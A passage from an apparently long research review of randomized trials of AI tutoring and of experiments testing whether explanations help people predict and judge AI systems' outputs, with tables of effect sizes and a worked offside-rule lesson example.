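|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
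| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the top three averaged 33%. The most useful comparison is between the first and last rows, because both groups had the AI write their code, but the last group then asked questions about it. That group had only two people, so its 86% could easily be luck. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. A trial that assigned people to these ways of using the AI could settle whether asking questions helped.

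The gap between the AI and no-AI groups was largest on quiz questions about finding errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function that should have been passed to Trio uncalled. Fixing that mistake requires some understanding of how Trio starts a task, which the quiz tested.

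### Why the effort matters

These results fit an older finding that Oreopoulos and colleagues summarise. People tend to learn more when they retrieve information from memory, explain their reasoning and work through errors than when they just look at solutions. Retrieving an idea makes it easier to retrieve again. Learners can also see from a failed attempt which part of their understanding is wrong, so they know what to correct. A learner who reads a solution straight away may follow every line and find it familiar, but gets no practice at producing it. Students therefore lose much of the learning when help spares them the effort of retrieving ideas and correcting mistakes.

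Other kinds of effort seem to do little good. In the Trio trial, programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but they scored no better on the quiz. The mastery rule made students answer more questions without improving their scores on the delayed test. Work that is too hard can also be unproductive, because a student with no idea how to begin may guess or give up. A good hint leaves the student with a step they can manage but still have to think about.

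None of these trials varied mental effort alone, and one earlier result seems to conflict with theirs. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with an AI code generator later did about as well without it as those who had trained without AI. After a week, the AI-trained group did slightly but not significantly better. But that group also had to modify code by hand during training, which may have preserved the mental effort that matters for learning.

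Work done with AI is a poor guide to what someone has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work while one builds skill and the other doesn't. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, and those who hadn't solved 3.86. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. But help-seekers' scores with AI still overstated what they could do without it.

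Ordinary assistants tend to remove the effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) call them short-sighted collaborators, designed to give complete answers at once, whereas a human mentor may put a learner's progress ahead of the immediate result. An overseer who asks such an assistant to explain an unfamiliar concept will probably get a clear explanation but no practice in using the concept.

### One lesson, taught badly and then well

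Suppose a spectator is learning the offside rule from video clips with an AI tutor. In the first clip, a striker receives a pass well beyond the defenders, with only the goalkeeper ahead of her. But she was level with the second-last opponent when her teammate kicked the ball, so she is not offside.

In the bad lesson, the spectator asks whether the striker is offside. The tutor immediately says she isn't, because she was level when the pass was played, and clearly explains the rule. The spectator agrees and asks the same question about the next four clips. The tutor is right all five times, and the spectator feels ready to judge a game. In the sixth clip, with the tutor switched off, another striker times her run well and receives the ball alone near the goal. The spectator wrongly calls her offside, as they would have before the lesson.

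In the good lesson, the tutor first asks the spectator whether the striker is offside and why. The spectator says she is, because she was beyond the defenders when the ball reached her. From this answer, the tutor can tell that the spectator is judging her position at the wrong moment. It asks which moment the rule is about and has the spectator pause the clip there. The spectator remembers that it is the moment of the pass, finds the frame, sees that the striker is level with the defenders and changes the verdict. If the spectator couldn't remember, the tutor would offer a choice between the pass and the arrival of the ball, and would explain the rule only after a wrong choice.

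The tutor then picks a clip that looks almost the same when the ball arrives, but in which the striker was offside because she was already a metre beyond the defenders when the pass was played. A spectator who has only learned to answer "not offside" will get it wrong. In the next clip, the goalkeeper has run upfield, and the striker is ahead of the ball with a single defender between her and the goal. The spectator says she is not offside because a defender is still nearer the goal than she is. The tutor asks the spectator to count opponents from the goal line, and the spectator finds that the second-last one is further from the goal than the striker, which makes her offside.

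Finally, the tutor shows a mix of new clips and gives no help until the spectator has judged them all. It does the same a week later, and if the spectator still misjudges clips with the goalkeeper upfield, the next lesson starts with that kind of clip. Compared with the bad lesson, the spectator has made more mistakes and covered fewer clips in the same time, but has had to judge each one before hearing the answer.

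## How much AI tutors raise learning in randomized trials

Randomized trials mostly find that students learn more with an AI tutor than without one. The effects range from about 0.3 standard deviations after an hour or two of tutoring to less than 0.1 after a school year. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison and the test, and from how little some students used the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

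### An hour with an AI tutor or a human expert

In summer 2026, Handshake AI, part of the careers platform Handshake, ran and funded a trial of tutoring for the GRE, an exam many American universities use to select graduate students. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 2,383 people, most aged 18 to 24.

Each person took a 27-question test, either in mathematics (Quantitative) or in reading and vocabulary (Verbal), and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an hour of typed conversation with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour on a video call with an expert human tutor, or an hour of educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Afterwards, everyone took a second test on the same concepts, with new questions that no tutor had seen. The AI tutors were general-purpose language models with short teaching instructions.

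The video group's scores rose by about 7.8 percentage points without any tutoring, probably because people had reviewed their mistakes and grown used to the test. The AI-tutored group gained 6.15 points more than the video group (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), and the human-tutored group gained 7.04 points more (3.88 to 10.20). On a test of 27 questions, 6.15 points is between one and two extra correct answers.

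In Northcutt and colleagues' trial, the AI tutors' advantage over the videos was 6.15 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations of scores on the first test (one standard deviation was about 20 points). This is the better figure to compare with other trials, because most of them also divide by the spread of scores. Dividing by the spread of learning gains instead gives 6.15 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 0.38. The 16.4 comes from the trial's test of whether AI and human tutoring were equivalent, which required the difference between them to be clearly smaller than 0.25 standard deviations of gains, or 4.09 points. One standard deviation of gains is therefore 4.09 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 16.4 points.

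Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 less to 1.03 more. This interval is well within the researchers' margin for calling the two equivalent. But the margin is generous, because human tutoring added only about seven points. In a large enough trial, an AI tutor could provide less than half that benefit and still count as equivalent. This trial's interval makes a shortfall of more than about a third unlikely.

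The results also showed equivalence on the Quantitative part of the exam alone, but not on the Verbal part, where the AI tutors were 2.19 points behind and the interval (0.07 to 4.31 points behind) extended past the equivalence margin. Only 140 of the 2,469 sessions had a human tutor, and many of these shared the same few tutors. A simpler analysis that grouped the sessions by tutor did not show equivalence for either part alone. The AI tutors evidently came close to the human experts overall, but the experts may still have a modest advantage in teaching language.

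The difference in cost is much clearer. The cheapest AI tutor, an open model called Gemma 4 31B, cost less than seven cents a session, and its students gained 12.7 points. The researchers priced an hour of human tutoring at $75, for a gain of 15.6 points. Each point therefore cost about half a cent with the AI and $4.81 with the human, or 918 times as much. These gains include points that students would have gained anyway, and counting only the gains beyond those of the video group lowers the ratio to roughly 840. For a paid overseer, the hour of working time spent learning would cost far more than the AI tutor.

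Paying more for the AI did not clearly help either. The 12 AI tutors that taught both parts of the exam cost between 7 cents and $21.24 a session, and their students' average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Northcutt and colleagues present the result as a first condition for self-reinforcing human improvement. But they tested people straight after the lesson, so it is unclear how much anyone remembered a month later. They also had no group that worked through GRE problems alone, so some of the benefit may have come from an hour of practice rather than from the tutor.

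### AI messages that human tutors check

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) also compared AI with human tutors, but in ordinary school mathematics. The seven-week trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, Eedi's platform offered help. For 91 pupils this was a written hint about the likely misconception, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor.

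The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor working alone or to one supervising LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted and could change or replace it before the pupil saw it. The table shows the share of correct answers after each kind of help.

| Question after the help | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervisor |
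|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. LearnLM may have been slightly worse or considerably better. The comparison was between different sessions with the same 74 pupils, so it can't show the effect of months with only one kind of tutor.

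The supervisors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with at most one or two characters changed. Many of their larger edits adjusted the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or run out of patience. Without supervisors, it might have lost some pupils' attention. But several tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these when working alone, the measured difference would be smaller than the real one.

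Trials in professional training provide some similar evidence. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials with 281 medical students who had no surgical experience and learned from an AI tutor, from an expert or on their own. In the largest trial, with 124 students, results did not differ significantly between the AI tutor and the expert. In another, students did better with the AI tutor.

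### Classes, revision and extra lessons

A human tutor is a demanding comparison, but most learners don't have one, so it is often more practical to test whether an AI tutor improves on a class or on studying alone.

Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor built for a Harvard physics course with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of mainly listening to a lecture. Each student had one lesson of each kind, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low write that the AI lesson roughly doubled learning gains on a test taken immediately afterwards. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students also needed less time with the AI tutor. The result is strong because the active-learning class was well designed, but it comes from just two lessons in one course.

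Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that students in the Harvard trial chose how long to spend, so the result combines better use of time with better teaching. In their own trial, they gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT or a similar tool.

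Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead. The advantage fell by nearly half in points but by only a quarter in standard deviations, because scores were less spread out on the later test. Comparisons of retention between trials therefore depend on which scale the researchers used.

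Students in this trial had unrestricted access to ChatGPT, which was not set up as a tutor. Similar access lowered later scores in the Turkish mathematics trial and the study of programmers learning Trio. One likely reason for the difference is how students used it. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the tool, mainly by asking for explanations, and only 9% as having it do the work. A week later, the first group was still ahead, but the second had lost the advantage seen in their essays. However, students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

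Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, compared an AI tutor with ordinary revision. Their trials took place in English secondary schools and covered biology, chemistry and physics topics that pupils had already studied in class for their GCSEs, the national exams they take at about 16. For four weeks, one group spent about 30 minutes a week with Medly, an AI tutoring platform, while the other had the same time to revise with anything else they liked.

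The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the other group. The effect size was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). Both groups revised for the same amount of time, so this is a fairer comparison than one with no teaching. But some of the gain may be exam technique, because Medly marks pupils' written practice answers by the exam boards' criteria and the test used exam-style questions. Only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the final one. The Medly group lost 28% of its pupils and the other group lost 33%, which could have biased the result in either direction.

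The World Bank's trial in Nigeria tested AI tutoring as an addition to school. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, invited students aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City to join an after-school English programme, and assigned places by lottery among those who volunteered. Students who got a place could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers kept them on task. The other volunteers had only their normal classes.

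Winning a place in the programme raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations on its own test, which covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The effect was 0.24 on the English questions alone and 0.21 on the schools' regular English exam. The exam result is the most convincing because the exam covered the whole year's material and the schools ran it independently.

Still, the winners had up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, and the trial can't separate the effect of those hours from that of the AI. A comparison group that spent the same sessions with a textbook and a teacher would have helped separate them. Also, only 64% of the winners and 50% of the others took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been equally motivated.

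### Trials that lasted a term or longer

The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee gives the best evidence on effects over a longer period. In each of 18 middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools also included some practice software.

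Over the two years, the programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year. The effect was 0.02 in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more. These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The estimated effect for a student who stayed throughout the second year was 0.14.

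No group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial doesn't directly measure what the AI added. Oreopoulos and Low instead compare the benefit per hour of practice with results from a separate, non-randomized study of Khan Academy without AI. They estimate a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour with Khanmigo. The other study found gains of 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in classrooms where practice led to mastery most efficiently. Because the Khanmigo estimate falls between these figures, practice alone could explain the benefit, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest contribution from the AI.

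Within the Khanmigo group, students who mastered more skills improved more, but chatting more with the tutor was not linked to greater improvement once the researchers accounted for mastery. Most students seldom used the tutor, even after a mistake, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering students an AI tutor than about the effect of being taught by one.

A longer trial does not always find a small effect. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. They encouraged instructors to design whatever AI aids they thought would help their students. These aids included coaches that asked questions, practice with feedback, and role-plays with simulated clients or colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start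 immediately or wait a term, then compared how much each group's exam results changed from earlier years.

The aids raised scores on supervised exams by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis by student (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 in the analysis by class (0.02 to 0.51). These intervals are wide, so the true effect could be as small as Khanmigo's or several times larger. The average class combined about three functions, and the trial was too small to show which of them helped.

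Li and colleagues attribute the effect to the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. That is plausible, but it also means that the people who built the aids knew the course and its exams well. About half of the students mentioned practice and exam preparation when saying what they valued most. Part of the effect may come from a close match between the aids and the exams.

### Why the effects shrink

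The table lists the trials roughly by how long students spent with the AI. Effects are in standard deviations unless it says otherwise.

| Trial | Comparison | Time with the AI | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topics at a US college | Same task without AI | Up to 35 minutes | Same day; a week later | 0.28; 0.21 |
| GRE | Unrelated videos | 1 hour | Same day | About 0.3 |
| GRE | Human expert | 1 hour | Same day | Close to 0 |
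| Physics at Harvard | Active-learning class | One lesson | Immediate | Gains about doubled |
| GCSE science | Pupils' own revision | About 2 hours in 4 weeks | Questions on the revised topics | 0.33 |
| Mathematics on Eedi | Human tutor alone | Short chats over 7 weeks | Next topic | 5.5 percentage points, uncertain |
| English in Nigeria | Normal classes only | Up to 18 hours in 6 weeks | Regular school exam | 0.21 |
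| Courses at 19 universities | Same courses without the aids | A term | Supervised exams | 0.26 to 0.32 |
| Remedial mathematics in Tennessee | Usual remedial sessions | About 6 to 11 hours a year | General mathematics test | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Measured effects are larger when the test stays close to the lesson. In the Eedi trial, supervised LearnLM beat written hints by 28 percentage points when pupils retried the same question, but by only 10 on the next topic. In Nigeria, the effect on English was a little smaller on the broad school exam than on the programme's own questions. The Tennessee test covered mathematics in general, including much that a student might never have practised on Khan Academy. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on tutors built from language models, finds far less evidence of lasting transfer than of good short-term performance.

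The choice of comparison matters at least as much. The GRE videos taught nothing relevant, so the measured effect of the AI tutors includes everything a student could learn from an hour's study. In Tennessee, both groups attended remedial sessions equally often, so Khanmigo's effect is the difference between using it and learning mathematics another way in the same lesson. The same review describes a conversational tutor called Ruffle&Riley that increased students' engagement but gave them no significant short-term advantage over reading.

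Short trials also tend to attract people who want to learn. Handshake invited about 70,000 students, paid participants $50 a session, and left out AI sessions in which people barely took part. Including those sessions made little difference to the comparison with human tutors, but everyone in the trial had chosen to join. In Nigeria, 52% of eligible students volunteered. The results of such trials apply mainly to people who are willing to take part, whereas the Tennessee students were in compulsory sessions because they had fallen behind.

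A long trial may involve little tutoring. The Tennessee timetable allowed more than two hours of remedial work a week, but students averaged about half an hour a week on Khan Academy, partly because schools shortened or cancelled sessions. Even in the second year, this added up to only about 11 hours. Everything else a student did in mathematics that year also affected the final score.

Low use is only part of the explanation, because the benefit per hour was also much smaller in Tennessee. An hour of GRE tutoring raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, some 40 times as much as an hour of practice in Tennessee. The different comparisons and tests explain some of this gap, but the first hour of tutoring probably also deals with the problems that are quickest to fix, such as a forgotten formula or an unfamiliar type of question.

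Extrapolating a short trial's effect to a longer period is therefore risky. De Simone and colleagues estimate that each session in Nigeria added about 0.031 standard deviations, and project a gain of 2.2 standard deviations from 72 sessions over a school year. They saw no sign that the benefit was levelling off, but they had data from only 12 sessions. Gains in the trials that lasted a term or longer were all far below 2.2.

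Small trials can also exaggerate effects for a statistical reason. Chung and colleagues describe a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which 31 of 44 studies of learning lasted eight weeks or less and a typical group had 35 to 37 students. With 36 students in each group, the standard error of an effect size is about √(2 ÷ 36) ≈ 0.24, so an estimate must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, or somewhat less if the researchers adjust for earlier scores. If the true effect were 0.2, a trial of this size would find a significant benefit only if chance inflated its estimate. Journals tend to favour significant results, so the published small trials probably overestimate how much AI tutors help.

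An organisation that trains overseers could require attendance and choose people who want to learn, in which case the short trials may be a reasonable guide to the first few hours of tutoring. If it only gave staff access to a tutor, the Tennessee result would be a better guide.

### Known subjects and new learners

None of these trials taught experts in the subject or taught a concept that was new to everyone. Eedi gave LearnLM an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, and nobody could write such explanations for a concept that exists only in a machine.

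The GRE tutors had less help, since they wrote their own practice problems and answers. When the tutor was GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, students disputed the answers to about 11% of the mathematics problems they attempted. Some of those students may have been wrong, but they could check an answer by working through the problem themselves. Someone learning a concept that only the AI understands would find it much harder to check what the AI taught them.

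The trials also had mixed results on whether stronger students benefit more, so they are a poor basis for predicting how experts would do. In Nigeria, students with better earlier results gained more from the programme. In GRE mathematics, the advantage over the videos was clear for the weaker half of students but uncertain for the top group, who had less room to improve. In the Taipei programming course, beginners seemed to gain most from having an algorithm choose the problems.

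Contractor and Reyes mention one study of experienced professionals. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. After using it, senior lawyers did better work on their own, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers could tell which of its suggestions were worth remembering. That would be encouraging for expert overseers, though the assistant was not a tutor and patent drafting is a skill people already have. The AlphaZero experiment did teach experts concepts that seemed new to people, but it was not a randomized trial.

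## Testing whether learners can judge an AI better

Someone can do well on an exam on a subject and still fail to notice when an AI gets that subject wrong. To test oversight, researchers would therefore give people new cases after the lesson and have them predict, without help, what the AI will do or judge whether its output is right. A comparison group that had learned in a different way would take the same test.

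### Predicting what an AI will do

A model's simulatability is how well people can predict its outputs. *ConSim* (2025) describes a kind of experiment in which a person reads about the task, studies examples with the model's answers, and then predicts its answers to new examples. Researchers can also show the person the model's answer to one question and ask how it would answer an altered version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this second method, called counterfactual simulation.

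Kim and colleagues, who proposed agentic interpretability, adapt the prediction test to concepts that belong to a machine. They write a concept as a function:

c = f(x, y)

- x is an input to the model and y is an output.
- c is the value of the concept for that case, such as "yes, it applies".
- f is the machine's own way of sorting cases, such as whether it would rate y as a good response to x.

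After talking with the model, the learner sees a new x, and sometimes a y, and gives their own value, ĉ. The score is the share of new cases in which ĉ equals c. In one example, a model teaches someone that it rates flowery language highly. Researchers then check whether that person can sort new responses into those the model would rate as good and those it wouldn't. For a chess concept, the learner would decide whether the concept applies to a new position.

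This test works even if the concept has no name and the learner can't describe it. But researchers need a way to find the true value of c for any new case. With a concept vector, they could compute a chess position's score and count the position as an instance if the score is above some threshold. When no such check is possible, Kim and colleagues would measure results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts were asked to find AlphaZero's moves, so they never had to recognise a position where the concept did not apply.

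### A test with 20 cases

Suppose a learner sees 20 new chess positions, and the concept applies in ten of them. Someone who guesses every time will get ten right on average and will often get 11 or 12, but has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more. A score of 15 is therefore good evidence that an individual learner has learned something. But if 100 people took the test and all guessed, about two would still reach 15, so researchers can't just pick out the best scorers and call them successes.

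People can score higher by guessing when the cases are unbalanced. If the concept applies in only four of the 20 positions, someone who always answers "no" gets 16 right without learning anything. Researchers can correct for this by averaging the success rates for positions where the concept applies and positions where it doesn't. Someone who always answers "no" then gets 0% on the four and 100% on the other 16, which averages to 50%.

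Learners can also do well on the test by using what they already know. A skin specialist could predict a medical AI's diagnoses by making their own, as long as both are usually right. The test therefore needs some cases where the AI's answer differs from what an expert would expect, and a comparison group with the same expertise.

A learner who predicts an AI's answers perfectly can still be bad at overseeing it. Suppose an AI answers 20 questions and gets five wrong. A learner who predicts all 20 answers but believes them will catch none of the five errors. If researchers ask whether each answer is right, this learner still scores 15 out of 20 by approving everything. Researchers should therefore report separately how many right answers people accept and how many wrong answers they reject.

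Comparing two ways of teaching takes many learners because individual scores vary widely. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated that 50 people per group would give its 20-case test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points, or slightly less than two cases.

### Planning with a model, then working alone

*When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can use what they learn from a model once they no longer have access to it. In the study, 118 people first discussed problem-solving strategies with a language model and then had to carry out a solution alone. This measures problem solving, which is not quite the same as judging an AI, but someone who can solve a problem is usually better able to check an answer to it.

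People tended to do better after working with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but the relationship was inconsistent, and some models were clear outliers. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability, which developers would have to train for deliberately. This makes sense because a benchmark usually checks only the model's own answer, so a model can raise its score by finding better solutions even if the people it works with can't follow its plans. Because benchmark rankings are an unreliable guide to what people will learn, an organisation that wants an AI tutor for its overseers would have to test the learners.

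Overseers may also have to apply what they know about one AI to another. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) explained to people how one AI makes decisions, then tested them on a related one. For example, the first AI might predict heart disease and the second diabetes. Excess weight might count equally in both predictions, while chest pain counts for more in heart disease. People who learned how the two AIs differed understood the second one better than people who saw only the first explanation or a separate explanation of each AI. They also remembered more of the factors, though learning this way took more mental effort.

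### Explanations that improved predictions

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in September 2026) tested concept explanations on a real car. The system, CW-Net, sits in the middle of the network that plans the car's movements. It turns the network's activity into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the rest of the planner has to use those scores to choose the car's actions. A display shows the safety driver which concepts are active. The design resembles a concept bottleneck model, but it changed driving performance by less than 1%, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). Tomov co-authored the study and works for Motional, which supplied the car.

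In one incident, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was detecting a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

In another, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the driver reasonably assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. The display showed that the planner was ignoring the cyclist and a backup system was braking when the car got too close. Once the driver knew this, they became more cautious around the cyclist. Both explanations predict that the car will stop on an ordinary approach, but they differ on what would happen if the backup failed.

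Individual incidents like these can't show how large or reliable the benefit is. The MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the explanations also significantly improved predictions in larger online studies, but gives no figures.

Drivers already knew every concept on the display. The safety driver learned only which of these concepts the car was using, and that was enough to change how they supervised it.

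Written explanations can also help people predict a language model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a variation. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the variation might specify a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation. Some of this improvement may have come from facts in the explanation, such as a cheetah's top speed, which would help people answer the variation even if they didn't understand the model.

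### Explanations that feel helpful

People often overestimate how well they understand things. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research by Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people feel they know how bicycles and zips work until they have to explain them in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI after reading explanations, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

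Many studies measure only whether people feel they understand an AI. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of how various AI systems had reached their decisions, with and without a written explanation from a language model. On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. Ratings rose most among people with the least experience of such charts. This may be because they had the most to learn, or because they were the least able to notice that they hadn't understood. Telling which would require a test of whether they could predict the systems' decisions.

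Baer and colleagues measured both the feeling and the ability. They told 200 people that an AI was sorting wavy lines into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip, but the lines also had random bumps of similar size elsewhere. A coloured highlight marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. It matched the correct stretch exactly for some people and overlapped it by only 85%, 70% or 55% for others. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 new lines without feedback.

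People with the correct highlight averaged 69% on the test, and 59% of them said they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, the average was 52.5%, hardly better than guessing, yet 37% still said they understood. Ratings of the explanations were somewhat related to test scores when the highlight was correct, but almost unrelated when it wasn't.

Even with the correct highlight, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 lines right. Twelve of those 23 could state the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Asking people to explain a concept could therefore miss some who can use it.

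An explanation can also make an AI's answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them. Each person judged eight AI answers, of which four were right, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw different material alongside the answers.

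| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of its reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their figures, the full reasoning did just as much to widen the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. It led people to accept more right answers, while they accepted wrong ones as often as before. The arguments for and against look better for oversight because people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers. Each percentage comes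 from only about 100 judgments, though, so a seven-point difference between two groups could easily be chance.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. A separate model wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not record how the first model had reached its answers. People still rated them helpful for understanding how it had reached them in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the first model's own reasoning. When people found the model's own reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers and gave the right verdict 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and gave the right verdict 66.7% of the time. Their confusion was evidently a useful warning, since most of the answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong.

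Working directly with an AI's concepts doesn't necessarily help people judge it better. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models with 12 skin specialists and trainees, who diagnosed photographs, and with 104 other people, who played blackjack. Many of the participants could see the model's concept scores and change them to see how its advice changed. The explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and people sometimes trusted the model when they shouldn't have. The model the specialists used was wrong on three of the ten photographs.

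### An irrelevant railway background

People may also see evidence of a flaw in an AI without recognizing it as a flaw. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each decision, the AI displayed five other pictures that it supposedly treated as similar. If all five showed someone close to the tracks, the AI was probably using distance, but if they all had the same background, it was probably relying on the background and might fail at another location.

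Participants watched a video warning them about pictures that were too similar, then rated the AI from 0 to 100. For each feature, the table compares their ratings when the feature stayed the same across the five pictures with their ratings when it varied.

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
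| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People sensibly preferred an AI that paid attention to the three relevant features. They should also have rated an AI lower for relying on the background, but on average they didn't. Of the 59 people, 40 showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background, and only 5 preferred a varied one. When the distance varied, people even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

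Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question than the one they faced. They may have considered which features matter for danger, decided that the background doesn't, and ignored it. A rating doesn't show whether someone overlooked the repeated background or noticed it and saw no harm in it. It would be better to ask participants what the AI will decide if the same trespasser appears in front of a different background. Someone who understood the flaw would say that the decision might change.

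### Separating understanding from the feeling of it

Cases are most informative when a correct and an incorrect understanding lead to different predictions. When the traffic cone was removed, for example, a driver who blamed the cone would have expected the car to continue, while a driver who knew about the imaginary vehicle would have expected it to stop. Cases where both drivers expect the same thing add to the score without showing which of them is right.

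Researchers can also record how sure the learner is of each prediction before revealing the answer. A learner who is 80% sure on average but right only 55% of the time is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Researchers can then check whether the learner is more confident when right than when wrong, which matters because an overseer with limited time has to know which of their own judgements to double-check.

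A comparison group could receive a false explanation that is as fluent as the true one. If both groups feel that they understand equally well, the feeling came from the style of the explanation. If only the group with the true explanation predicts better, they learned something from its content. Baer and colleagues came close to this design with their misplaced highlights.

The explanation has to be removed before the test. In the studies by Baer, Palod, and Hong and Roth, people could still see it while they answered, so the results show how useful an explanation is while people can see it. An overseer who has learned a concept should be able to use it without the explanation, even a week later. Practice may help. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) describes exercises after an explanation as a promising way to counter false feelings of understanding, so a tutor could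 include prediction tests in the lesson.

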